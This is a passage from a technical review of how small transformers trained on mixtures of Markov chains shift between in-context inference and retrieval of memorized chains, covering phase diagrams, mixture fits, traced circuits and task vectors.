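$$L_k^{\text{unigram}} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi^{(k)}_{x_s}, \qquad L_k^{\text{bigram}} = \prod_{s=2}^{t} T^{(k)}_{x_{s-1}x_s} .$$

Unigram retrieval ignores the order of states when it identifies the chain, but its prediction still depends on the current state because it uses that state's row in each stored matrix.

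An inference algorithm estimates the next-state probabilities from the input alone. Unigram inference predicts each state in proportion to how often it has occurred. Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state:

$$P^{\text{unigram}}(j) = \frac{n_j}{t}, \qquad P^{\text{bigram}}(j) = \frac{1 + n_{x_t j}}{C + n_{x_t}} .$$

Here $n_j$ counts occurrences of $j$, $n_{x_t j}$ counts moves from the current state to $j$, and $n_{x_t}$ counts all moves out of the current state. Adding 1 to the count of every move gives some probability to moves that don't appear in the context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a constant to the counts gives the best possible predictions when the rows are drawn as in Park and colleagues' work.

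All four algorithms can be read as Bayesian inference, and Park and colleagues point out that retrieval and inference differ only in their priors. The prior for retrieval covers only the $K$ training chains, while the prior for inference covers all possible chains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* calls the retrieval algorithms 1-Mem and 2-Mem and the inference algorithms 1-Gen and 2-Gen, where the number is how many successive states the algorithm counts together.

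Inference is an in-context strategy in the same sense as ICL in the labelling task. Retrieval is a hybrid, like CIWL, but the roles of context and weights are reversed. In retrieval, the context determines which information to look up, and the weights supply it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not ones from Park and colleagues. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two equally common training chains. The "sticky" chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the "restless" chain with probability 0.1. The context is 1 1 1 2 2.

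The context contains three stays and one switch. The sticky chain produces these moves with probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$, and the restless chain with probability $0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$. Bigram retrieval therefore weights the sticky chain over the restless one by 81 to 1 and predicts another 2 with probability $0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1 \approx 0.89$. Unigram retrieval weights the chains equally, because both spend half their time in each state, so it averages 0.9 and 0.1 and predicts another 2 with probability 0.5.

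Bigram inference counts the moves out of state 2. There is only one, and it leads back to 2, so the predicted probability that the next state is 2 is $(1+1)/(2+1) \approx 0.67$. Unigram inference counts how often each state appears, and two of the five states in the sequence are 2s.

| Algorithm | Probability of 2 after 1 1 1 2 2 | After the same states in the order 1 2 1 1 2 | After a long context, ending in 2, from an unseen chain that stays with probability 0.6 |
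|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram retrieval | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bigram inference | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Unigram inference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the sticky chain produced 1 1 1 2 2, the right answer is 0.9, and bigram retrieval gets close to it after only four transitions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* notes that identifying a known chain generally takes a shorter sequence than estimating its probabilities from scratch.

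By a rough calculation for ten-state chains like those of Park and colleagues, each observed move raises the log odds of the true chain over any given wrong one by about 0.9 on average, multiplying the odds by roughly 2.5. A few dozen moves are usually enough to single out one chain from 128. Bigram inference has to estimate ten probabilities for each state, but a sequence of 512 visits each state only about 50 times. Its KL error is about 0.07 even at the end of the sequence. Retrieval therefore reaches a lower training loss if the weights can hold the matrices, and more training does not remove this advantage.

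On an unseen chain, bigram retrieval loses its advantage and predicts worse than bigram inference. In the last column of the table, the true chain stays with probability 0.6, which matches neither stored chain. Bigram retrieval's odds in favour of the sticky chain are $9^{\text{stays} - \text{switches}}$. After 20 moves with 12 stays and 8 switches, the odds are 6,561 to 1, and the prediction settles near 0.9. Bigram inference keeps counting transitions and settles near 0.6.

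More context makes retrieval worse in this case. With no context, it averages the two chains and predicts 0.5, for a KL error of about 0.02. With a long context, it puts nearly all its weight on the sticky chain, and the error rises to about 0.23. The effect is strong here because there are only two chains and both are extreme. Park and colleagues found a more general reason in their ten-state chains. With that many states, a new random matrix is usually further from the nearest training matrix than from the average of the training matrices. Putting more weight on the best match therefore moves the prediction further from the truth.

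### How the tests separate the four algorithms

Park and colleagues designed two tests that need no access to the weights. One checks whether the network uses the order of the states, and the other checks whether it relies on the training chains.

The order test shuffles the context. Shuffling leaves the count of each state unchanged but scrambles the pairs, so it should affect only the bigram algorithms. The example table shows this for one reordering, where bigram retrieval drops from 0.89 to 0.11 while the unigram predictions stay the same. The score is the increase in error, divided by the error of a predictor that ignores the current state and always outputs the chain's stationary distribution:

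$$\text{bigram use} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{shuffled}} \Vert T^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat T \Vert T^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{stationary}} \Vert T^*)} .$$

The test for retrieval uses a chain that the network has not seen. Park and colleagues also draw a fresh set of $K$ random matrices as a control. They extract the network's estimated matrix $\hat T$ and find its nearest match in the training set and in the control set:

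$$\text{proximity to retrieval} = 1 - \frac{\min_{T \in \text{training}} \mathrm{KL}(T \Vert \hat T)}{\min_{T \in \text{control}} \mathrm{KL}(T \Vert \hat T)} .$$

A network that only counts should land about as close to the training matrices as to the control matrices, so the ratio should average about 1 and the score about 0. If the network reproduces a training matrix exactly, the score is 1. The control set must be the same size as the training set, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Park and colleagues average both scores over many chains and limit them to between 0 and 1.

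The two scores divide the combinations of training time and data diversity ($K$) into four regions, called algorithmic phases. In each phase, one algorithm describes the model's predictions. Park and colleagues also compared the model's predictions directly with those of each algorithm. In each phase, the closest algorithm was the one identified by the two scores.

### The phase diagram

| Training chains ($K$) | Algorithms that describe the network's predictions, in order of appearance |
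|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| 64 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

The network first learns to count states and later learns to use pairs of states. With few chains, it begins to recognise them at the unigram stage and never relies mainly on bigram inference. With 2,048 chains, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear before training ended. Between these extremes, mostly from 32 to 1,024 chains, ICL is transient because bigram inference appears and bigram retrieval later replaces it.

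Park and colleagues compare error at training step 839 as the number of training chains, $K$, varies. Error on seen chains rises slightly as $K$ grows, because there is more to learn. Error on unseen chains falls slowly until $K = 64$, then drops abruptly, and above 64 the two errors are nearly equal. The model therefore needs a minimum number of training chains to handle new ones.

That minimum increases with further training, because retrieval gradually takes over at higher values of $K$. It also depends on the network. With vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64, Park and colleagues observed bigram inference only with 1,024 or more chains. The capacity and relative speed of the underlying circuits help determine these boundaries.

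Two other groups found a similar threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reproduces all four phases in a two-layer network and puts the lower edge of the bigram-inference phase at about 94 chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, used chains with 30 states and varied the number of chains from 1 to 10,000 and the size of the network's vectors from 8 to 512. Large networks trained on few chains memorized them and did badly on new ones. With enough chains, networks above a minimum size switched suddenly to estimating the probabilities from the context. Networks with vectors of up to 32 numbers learned neither strategy.

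Lepage and colleagues also trained on a single chain but relabelled its 30 states at random in every sequence. The network handled new chains about as well as one trained on a new random chain for every sequence. Relabelling turns one chain into as many different matrices as there are ways to order 30 states, so storing one no longer helps. This suggests that performance on new chains depends on how many different matrices the network would have to store, not on how independently they were drawn.

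### Performance on unseen chains rises and falls

At $K = 128$, error on both seen and unseen chains drops sharply around step 600, when bigram inference appears. Afterwards, error on seen chains keeps falling slowly, while error on unseen chains starts to rise. As in the labelling task, the training loss does not reflect this loss of generalization.

In a more extreme test, Park and colleagues gave networks the repeating pattern 0 1 2 0 1 2, which their random chains would almost never produce. During the bigram-inference phase, the network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. Once bigram retrieval had taken over, accuracy fell to a third, because the network followed the transitions of the training chain that best matched the pattern.

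### Fitting the network's predictions as a mixture

The phase diagram assigns one algorithm to each region, but the change from one to another can be gradual. To measure intermediate states, Park and colleagues described the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. For each checkpoint and each $K$, they looked for the weights $w_a$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left\Vert P_{\text{network}} - \sum_a w_a P_a \right\Vert^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1 .$$

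This method, called linear interpolation of algorithms, fits four numbers per checkpoint on sequences from 300 chains drawn from the training mixture.

The fit is very close, with a squared error usually around 0.001 on probabilities that sum to 1, rising to about 0.005 near the boundaries between phases. To see whether any four predictors would fit as well, Park and colleagues replaced the algorithms with four arbitrary predictors, such as a fixed random matrix. The weights then stayed nearly constant throughout training and showed no phases. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones received weights near zero.

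Park and colleagues track the weights at $K = 64$, where performance on unseen chains rises and falls as it does at $K = 128$. Early on, most of the weight is on unigram inference, and it then moves to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, it begins to shift slowly towards bigram retrieval, which has the lower error on seen chains.

The invented two-chain example shows how such a shift affects an unseen chain. With a long context, bigram inference correctly predicts 0.6, while bigram retrieval predicts 0.9. If retrieval has a weight of 0.1 and inference has the rest, the mixture predicts 0.63, with a KL error of only about 0.002. At a retrieval weight of 0.5, the prediction is 0.75 and the error is 0.05. At a weight of 1, the error is 0.23. Performance on unseen chains therefore declines slowly at first and then faster, even if the weights shift at a constant rate.

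Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on seen chains, then used them to predict the network's error on unseen ones. The predicted error rose and fell with the measured error but was always slightly too high, so the network does better on unseen chains than a fixed mixture would. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on retrieval when a sequence looks familiar. If so, the weights would depend on the input, which a fit with fixed weights would miss.

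The network's predictions on unseen chains are further evidence that the weights depend on the input. Late in training at $K = 32$, these predictions resemble bigram retrieval when the context is short and unigram inference when it is long, so the error rises and then falls as the context grows.

The fit can also reveal changes that are hard to see in the training loss. With learned position embeddings and $K = 128$, the network relied on unigram retrieval for a long time, and both bigram algorithms appeared much later. When bigram inference appeared, error on unseen chains fell sharply, but error on seen chains barely changed and fell smoothly throughout training.

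*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also treats a network's predictions as a weighted average, but of only two predictors, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. It calculates the weights from a formula with three adjustable constants instead of fitting them at every checkpoint. On Balls and Urns and two other tasks, the formula predicted the network's output well even for amounts of training and diversity that were not used to fit the constants. This makes it less likely that a mixture fits well only because its weights can be refitted at each checkpoint.

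### What the mixture fit cannot show

Even if a blend of the four algorithms closely fits the network's output, the network may not compute that output by adding the outputs of four separate circuits.

A single circuit can produce a blend. D'Angelo and colleagues analysed an induction circuit whose second layer matches the current state imperfectly, so that it also puts some attention on positions that do not match. For chains in which only the current state matters, and without a special token at the start of the sequence, their formula simplifies to

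$$P(j) = \frac{m_j + (e^\beta - 1)\, n_{x_t j}}{m + (e^\beta - 1)\, n_{x_t}} ,$$

where $m_j$ counts occurrences of $j$ after the first position, $m$ is the total of these counts, and $\beta$ is the strength of the match. When $\beta$ is zero, the circuit does unigram inference. When $\beta$ is very large, it does bigram inference without the added 1. In between, it computes an average of the two. If a tenth of the moves start from the current state and $e^\beta = 11$, each gets a weight of one half. A mixture fit could therefore report a gradual change from unigram to bigram inference while one circuit was simply sharpening its attention.

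A weight near zero doesn't prove that a circuit is absent either. The Flip evaluator had the same limitation. Park and colleagues say they do not know whether bigram inference survives unused after bigram retrieval takes over, or whether it forms below 64 chains but stays hidden because retrieval forms first. To find out, they would have to disable retrieval without damaging the rest of the network, which they did not know how to do.

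Park and colleagues proposed the four algorithms rather than deriving them from the network. They also tried two retrieval algorithms that identify a chain and then predict from its stationary distribution, but these added little. This makes it less likely that they missed an important algorithm, though they would not notice one that makes nearly the same predictions as an algorithm on their list.

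Showing that the circuits are separate therefore requires evidence from inside the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides this evidence by tracing a different circuit for each phase.

### Preliminary evidence from inside the network

Park and colleagues also looked inside their networks, although they describe the resulting evidence as preliminary. They first searched the second layer's feed-forward block for stored transition matrices. Each neuron there adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active, and this vector translates into a set of next-state probabilities. For each row of a transition matrix, they found the neuron whose probabilities were closest. If the network stores the training chains, rows from those chains should have closer matches than rows from unseen chains.

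| Network | Average KL error, rows from seen chains | Average KL error, rows from unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 chains | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Trained on 64 chains | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Trained on 2,048 chains | 0.17 | 0.18 |

A network with random weights scored 0.34. As the mixture fit predicts, the gap between seen and unseen chains is clear at $K = 4$, where bigram retrieval dominates at the end of training, and almost vanishes at $K = 2{,}048$, where bigram inference dominates. But at $K = 64$, the setting that matters most for the loss of ICL, the gap is only 0.02, even though retrieval dominates there by the end of training.

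The gap may be small because the method looks for one neuron per row. When Park and colleagues combined several neurons, they needed more of them to reconstruct a row as $K$ grew. The networks may therefore spread each stored matrix over many neurons, much as the labelling network seems to spread its 12,800 pairings over eight heads.

Attention gives clearer evidence of a change. Park and colleagues trained a network with one head per layer on 64 chains, so that they would not have to choose which heads to look at.

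| Training step | Algorithm | Where the first-layer head attends | Where the second-layer head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Unigram inference | Most earlier positions | Most earlier positions, almost evenly |
| 855 | Bigram inference | The previous state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| About 110,000 | Bigram retrieval | The previous state, and partly the current one | All positions, almost evenly |

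The pattern at step 855 is an induction circuit. By the end of training, the first layer still attends to the previous state, but the second layer no longer matches anything. In the labelling network, by contrast, the first layer changed and the second kept its function.

At the boundaries between phases, the attention patterns look like a blend of the patterns on either side. Park and colleagues averaged the patterns from the two neighbouring phases, and the result correlated strongly with the real pattern. This supports the idea that both algorithms contribute during the transition, but a single head that changes gradually would also be expected to produce this resemblance. These observations are all correlational, since Park and colleagues did not intervene on the attention patterns or the neurons. They name such experiments as the next step.

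### A check on Llama 3.1

Park and colleagues also tested whether full language models can predict a Markov chain from the context alone. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They drew a new random chain over ten states, wrote the states as the digits 0 to 9 separated by commas, and measured the models' predictions for the next digit.

When the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the models did better than unigram inference but worse than bigram inference, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence was Markovian, or that each state depended only on the previous one, reduced its error considerably.

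These models use some information about the order of the states in their input, since they beat a predictor that only counts the states. Park and colleagues tested finished models and not checkpoints, so the result does not show whether training went through the same phases. They also did not fit the mixture to Llama's predictions. An error between those of the two inference algorithms could come from a blend of both, from inaccurate counting of pairs, or from a method outside the four.

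## The circuits that carry out the four algorithms

Park and colleagues had only correlational evidence that separate circuits carry out the four algorithms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy cut the connections in a similar network one at a time and found a different circuit in each phase. The first layer attends to the previous state in both bigram circuits, which differ mainly in what the second layer does next.

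### Four readouts of attention

Gibson and colleagues trained a network with two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward block, using vectors of 64 numbers. They trained it for a million steps on sequences of 256 states, with $K$ ranging from 8 to 1,024. To measure where each layer attends, they first reduced the attention weights to four numbers and followed these through training.

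One number is the average weight that the first layer gives to the state just before the current one. It is 1 if the layer attends only there and close to zero if the layer spreads its attention over a long sequence. Another measures induction. It is the total weight that the second layer puts on states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state:

$$\phi_\beta = \Big\langle \sum_{i} [s_{i-1}=s_n]\, A^{(2)}_{ni} \Big\rangle ,$$

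where $s_n$ is the current state and the square bracket is 1 when the two states are equal and 0 otherwise. A perfect induction head scores 1. With ten states, a head that attends evenly to everything scores about 0.1.

The other two numbers give the effective number of positions each layer attends to, calculated as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the attention weights. A head that attends equally to two positions scores 2, and one that attends equally to 256 positions scores 256.

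In both unigram phases, the first layer attends to most of the sequence without favoring the previous state. When the network enters either bigram phase, the first layer's weight on the previous state rises sharply, and the effective number of positions it attends to drops. The second layer concentrates on the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state under bigram inference, but spreads its attention widely under bigram retrieval. Park and colleagues had seen the same patterns at three points in one training run, and these measurements show them across many values of $K$.

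The readouts can't distinguish unigram inference from unigram retrieval, because the first layer averages the whole sequence in both. The two algorithms differ in how the feed-forward blocks use that average, and attention weights don't show this.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Every block reads the sum of the earlier contributions to the residual stream, so we can treat each contribution as a separate connection, or edge, to the block that reads it. Gibson and colleagues also split each attention layer into its queries, its keys and the weighted sum of its values, which gave 23 edges in total.

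To ablate an edge, they recorded the vector that travels along it for 512 sequences and replaced it with its average over those sequences. The input to the receiving block becomes

$$\tilde x = x - \big(x_{\text{source}} - \langle x_{\text{source}} \rangle\big).$$

This ablation removes the sequence-specific part of the source's contribution. All the other blocks still receive the source's real output, so the test is narrower than removing a whole head. The edge's importance is the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the ablation.

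They kept the edges with normalized importance above 0.25. Ablating edges one at a time can miss a connection that has a backup, so they then ablated all the discarded edges together and checked whether adding or removing individual edges helped. This check changed at most two edges in any circuit. They traced the inference circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the retrieval circuits in one trained on 32.

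| Algorithm | First attention layer | First feed-forward block | Second attention layer | Second feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages all states so far | Turns the average into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages all states so far | Combines the average with the current state | Little used | Helps look up the stored probabilities |
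| Bigram inference | Fetches the previous state | Re-encodes the pair of states | Averages what followed earlier matches | Turns the average into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | Fetches the previous state | Embeds the pair of states | Averages the embeddings of all pairs | Looks up the stored probabilities |

The edges that carry the current state have almost no importance in the unigram inference circuit but matter for unigram retrieval, as the algorithms would suggest. A one-layer network went through both unigram phases but neither bigram phase, as we would expect if each bigram circuit needs two rounds of attention.

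### Bigram inference

The bigram inference circuit is an induction circuit that averages over all matches instead of copying from one. Gibson and colleagues call it a statistical induction head.

The first layer has to add the previous state to each position's vector without disturbing the current state. Ten states take up at most ten of the vector's 64 dimensions, so the layer can write the previous state in directions that the current state doesn't use. When the second layer matches strictly, its output encodes the share of moves out of the current state that led to each next state. The last feed-forward block then has to turn these shares into logarithms, because the network's output scores have to be log-probabilities and no linear map can do the conversion.

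These shares lack the added 1 in the formula for bigram inference. After 1 1 1 2 2, for example, strict matching predicts another 2 with certainty, while the formula gives it a probability of 0.67. D'Angelo and colleagues show how an induction circuit can supply the correction when every sequence begins with a start token. The second layer always gives the start token some attention, and what it copies from there adds equally to every state. If the start token's weight is $C$ times the weight of one match, this adds exactly 1 to each state's count.

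The Markov-mixture sequences begin directly with a state, so networks can't use this method. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers without a start token, the networks relied on imperfect matching, which mixes in the overall frequencies of the states. If the match strength $\beta$ satisfies $e^\beta = 3$, imperfect matching also gives 0.67 in the example. But the pull towards the overall frequencies doesn't fade as the context grows, whereas the effect of an added 1 does. A network without a start token therefore has to trade off accuracy between short and long contexts, unless its feed-forward blocks correct for the difference.

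The traced circuit matches the usual description of an induction head, except that the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the first feed-forward block. In the standard version, it computes them directly from the state embeddings and the output of the first attention layer. Gibson and colleagues consider the two arrangements equivalent and suggest that the block may clean up the pair representation. An induction circuit doesn't need the block, since the loss still showed the sudden drop that marks the formation of an induction head when they trained a two-layer transformer without it.

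### Bigram retrieval

To retrieve the right chain, the network has to identify it from the context. Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit that does this as an encoder, a pool and a decoder. The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first feed-forward block encodes each pair of successive states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them, and the second feed-forward block $\psi$ decodes the average together with the current state:

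$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n) .$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, an internal summary of the input that indicates to later layers which task or chain produced it. Gibson and colleagues call the whole circuit a task recognition head, although it includes two attention layers and two feed-forward blocks. Other researchers had already found task vectors in large language models, but Gibson and colleagues say nobody had found a circuit that builds and uses them.

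Averaging suits this job because the evidence for a chain adds up over pairs. The logarithm of the bigram likelihood of chain $k$, divided by the number of pairs, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\log L_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log T^{(k)}_{s_{i-1}s_i} .$$

This is an average of pair embeddings, with one entry per chain. In the invented example with the sticky and restless chains, the sequence 1 1 1 2 2 has three stays and one switch. The average is about −0.65 for the sticky chain and −1.75 for the restless one. Multiplying the difference of 1.10 by the four pairs gives 4.39, the logarithm of 81, which matches the odds of 81 to 1 for the sticky chain. The network doesn't have to store its evidence in this form, but the example shows that adding up pairs one at a time loses nothing essential. The decoder would also need some information about the length of the context, since the same average is stronger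 evidence after 400 pairs than after four.

#### Why the pair embedding must be nonlinear

The first attention layer can already combine two states in one vector, so it may seem that the second layer could average those vectors directly. The problem is that the first layer combines them by addition. Suppose the embedding of a pair is $U s_{i-1} + V s_i$, where $U$ and $V$ are matrices and each state is written as a vector with a single 1. Its average is

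$$U\,\langle s_{i-1}\rangle + V\,\langle s_i\rangle ,$$

which contains only how often each state occurs. The information about which states follow which has disappeared, and the circuit could do no better than unigram retrieval.

The sticky and restless chains show the problem. Write state 1 as $x=+1$ and state 2 as $x=-1$. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so over a long sequence any weighted sum of $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ averages about zero for both. But the absolute value $|x_{i-1}+x_i|$ is 2 when the chain stays and 0 when it switches, so it averages about 1.8 for the sticky chain and 0.2 for the restless one. A feed-forward block can compute this absolute value with two hidden units, one that responds when the sum is positive and one when it is negative.

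The induction circuit avoids this problem because its second layer weights each position by how well its key matches the query, instead of averaging evenly. The weight depends on the previous state, while the copied value depends on the state that followed it. Attention therefore supplies the nonlinear step itself, so bigram inference can work without feed-forward blocks before the second attention layer, but bigram retrieval with even pooling cannot.

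Unigram retrieval doesn't have this requirement either. It adds up evidence from individual states, so the first attention layer can average the state embeddings directly.

### Tests of the task vector

#### Moving the task vector between sequences

The encoder-pool-decoder account predicts that the second attention layer carries the identity of the chain but not the current state, which reaches the decoder by another route.

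Gibson and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran the network on a sequence from chain B and recorded the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain A, replacing that layer's output with the recorded one. The network predicted the next state by applying B's transition probabilities to the current state of the sequence from A.

The two invented chains show why this result is informative. Sequence A comes from the sticky chain and ends in state 2, and sequence B comes from the restless chain and ends in state 1. Without patching, the network should predict another 2 with probability 0.9. If the patch carried B's complete prediction, the probability of a 2 would also be 0.9, because the restless chain usually moves from 1 to 2. The probability drops to 0.1 only if the patch carries the identity of B's chain without B's current state, because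 the restless chain rarely stays in 2.

The patching test worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the traced circuit is incomplete. At $K=32$, the few edges that passed the threshold, after refinement, reproduce the network's predictions reasonably well. At 64 and 128, a network restricted to the same circuit performs poorly, and restoring one extra edge at a time helps only a little. The patching result suggests that these networks still build a task vector and use it to choose the chain, although they also rely on connections outside the traced circuit.

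A similar patch worked for unigram retrieval, where the task vector comes from the first attention layer. Moving that layer's output from one sequence to another also changed which chain the network followed. The two retrieval algorithms therefore share a general design but differ in what they average and where.

#### How much the vector reveals about the chain

If training builds a vector that identifies the chain, vectors from different chains should become easier to tell apart. Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 64 chains and plotted its task vectors in two dimensions, using a method that places similar vectors near each other. The points formed diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters, one for each chain, later.

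They also estimated the mutual information between the vector and the chain, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For $K$ equally likely chains, its maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 5 bits for 32 chains and 7 bits for 128. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training.

This estimate was calculated from the weights rather than measured directly on many task vectors. They recorded the first feed-forward block's output for each of the 100 possible pairs. They then used each chain's pair probabilities to calculate the mean and spread of the average output over 128 pairs, assuming that these averages follow a bell curve. The formula for the spread also treats successive pairs as independent, although each pair shares a state with the next. They left out the network trained on 64 chains, whose estimate fell late in training, a fall they attribute to the method.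 The upward trend is more reliable than the exact number of bits.

#### Which chain, or which pairs?

A vector that identifies the chain could represent how likely each training chain is, or it could record the pair frequencies, which the decoder would then compare with the stored chains. The patching test gives the same result in both cases.

These two options are more similar than they seem, because the task vector is always an average over pairs. In effect, it compresses 100 pair frequencies into 64 numbers. The options differ in whether those numbers keep a general record of the frequencies or mainly the combinations that separate the training chains.

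To find out, Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to read the identity of the chain from the task vector and another to read the transition frequencies in sequences from unseen chains. A decoder's raw score means little here, since a vector built for either purpose contains some information useful for the other. They therefore compared each score with two reference points:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \frac{\mathcal L_{\text{network}} - \mathcal L_{\text{purpose-built}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{other purpose}} - \mathcal L_{\text{purpose-built}}} .$$

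Here $\mathcal L$ is the decoder's error. The purpose-built vectors come from a simplified model trained only for the task in question, and the other reference vectors are trained only for the opposite task. A score of 0 means the network's vector is as good as a purpose-built one, and a score of 1 means it is no better than one trained for the opposite task.

The score for the transition frequencies was above 1 at every vector size and number of chains that Gibson and colleagues tried, so the network's vectors revealed less about the frequencies than vectors built only to identify chains. The score for chain identity was below 1 when the number of chains was small enough for the vector size. The researchers conclude that the task vector represents which chain is likely.

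The evidence is strongest with few chains. When there are many chains relative to the size of the task vector, neither score is below 1, and the test gives no positive result. Both decoders are also linear, but the network block that reads the task vector is nonlinear, so it could use information that the decoders miss.

### The same circuit can also generalize

The encoder-pool-decoder design can work without stored chains. Suppose the task vector has one entry for each of the 100 possible pairs, and the encoder adds 1 to the entry for its input pair. The average is then a complete table of pair frequencies. The decoder can pick out the ten entries for pairs that begin with the current state and divide each by their sum, which gives the same answer as counting with an induction head.

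Gibson and colleagues tested this with a simplified network that could only work this way. They gave the first feed-forward block direct access to each pair, replaced the second attention layer with a plain average, and varied the size of the task vector. With a task vector of about 100 numbers or more and very many chains, the network predicted unseen chains about as well as bigram inference, although it could not form an induction head. With few chains, it memorized them instead, even when the vector was large enough to hold the whole table. Generalizing this way therefore requires both a large vector and diverse data.

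The same result held in the full transformer when the second attention layer was forced to attend evenly to every position. This constraint rules out an induction head, but all four phases still appeared once the network's vectors had about 100 dimensions.

Two different circuits can therefore carry out bigram inference. In the ordinary network with 64-number vectors, the attention readouts show that the induction circuit does so. In a wider network, good predictions on unseen chains could come from either circuit, so we would also have to check whether the second layer matches or pools. A fit to the network's predictions, like the one Park and colleagues used, could not distinguish the two circuits.

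### What each setting reuses

The change from bigram inference to bigram retrieval corresponds to the change from ICL to CIWL in the labelling task, but different layers change.

| | Labelling task | Mixture of Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier strategy | ICL | Bigram inference |
| Later strategy | CIWL | Bigram retrieval |
| First-layer attention | Changes from the previous token to the label itself | On the previous state before and after |
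| Second-layer attention | Matches the query to a label before and after | Changes from matching to averaging everything |
| Source of the answer after the change | A label in the input | Probabilities stored in the weights |
| Weight transplants | Confirm that the second layer is reusable and that the first drives the change | None reported by Park and colleagues or by Gibson and colleagues |

The last row limits what we can conclude, because neither of the two groups that looked inside networks trained on Markov mixtures reports a weight transplant. The patching experiment moves activations between two sequences in one trained network, so it can't show which weights carried over from an earlier phase of training.

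Two layers can attend to the same positions while their weights differ. The first layer also includes the first feed-forward block, whose output changed during training. The rise in the estimate of information about the chain shows this, because the estimate uses only that block's output for each pair. An induction circuit only needs a clear record of both states, while retrieval needs an embedding that separates the training chains. Attention may change a little too, since the first layer of the single-head network that Park and colleagues examined ended up attending partly to the current state as well.

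Another difficulty is that the traced retrieval circuit comes from a network trained on 32 chains. Networks trained on so few chains never rely on an induction head, so this circuit didn't replace bigram inference. The network's first layer does change from averaging states to fetching the previous state, and the averaging moves to the second layer.

The best evidence from a network that did go through bigram inference comes from the one trained on 128 chains, where retrieval needs many more edges. Some of these could be left over from the induction circuit, much as the labelling network's heavy dependence on its first layer may be left over from ICL. But the network trained on 64 chains also needs the extra edges, and this kind of network only starts to form induction heads at roughly 94 chains. More chains may be enough to make the circuit more complicated, whatever came before it.

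Transplants like those in the labelling task could test whether the first layer is shared. One could combine the first layer from the peak of bigram inference with the second layer from the end of training. If the first layer is shared, the combined network should retrieve stored chains about as well as the finished one. If the feed-forward block has to change first, retrieval should be poor. A finer version would transplant the first attention layer and the first feed-forward block separately. Another experiment could train a network on few chains, starting with the first attention layer from a bigram inference network. If already having a previous-state head speeds up bigram retrieval, that would suggest the kind of cooperation that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found.

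Both later strategies are hybrids that use the input to select a stored character-label pairing or transition matrix. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that CIWL may be related to task recognition, in which a model uses its input to identify a task it has already learned.

The hybrids differ in where the answer comes from. This may explain why different layers persist, if the network keeps whichever step the two strategies share. ICL and CIWL share their last step, copying a label from the context, and the network keeps its second layer. Bigram inference and bigram retrieval both start from pairs of neighbouring states, so both need a head that attends to the previous state. Inference then takes its answer from the context, while retrieval has to produce probabilities that may not appear in the input.

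This explanation rests on only two tasks, and their networks differ in design. The labelling network has no feed-forward blocks, so it could not have built an encoder and decoder like those in the retrieval circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also trained versions with feed-forward blocks but did not repeat the transplants in them. Repeating them would show whether the second layer still persists when the network can also store its associations in feed-forward blocks.

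## What decides which circuit forms first and whether it is replaced

In the Markov-chain task, the number of training chains largely determines which of these circuits a network uses and for how long. Gibson and colleagues explain the order in which the circuits form by a race between them, and the final outcome by whether the network can store all the chains. Others explain the same rise and fall without a race, and in one case without separate circuits.

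### The race between induction and retrieval

Suppose that a network contains two circuits, $a$ and $b$, which give the correct next state the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, and that the network's prediction mixes the two:

$$p = g\,p_a + (1-g)\,p_b .$$

The gate $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss is $-\log p$, so gradient descent changes the gate at a rate proportional to $(p_a - p_b)/p$. The gate moves towards whichever circuit gives the correct state the higher probability. It also scales the training signal that each circuit receives, by $g/p$ for circuit $a$ and $(1-g)/p$ for circuit $b$. The circuit that gives the correct state the lower probability therefore comes to count for less in the prediction and to learn more slowly.

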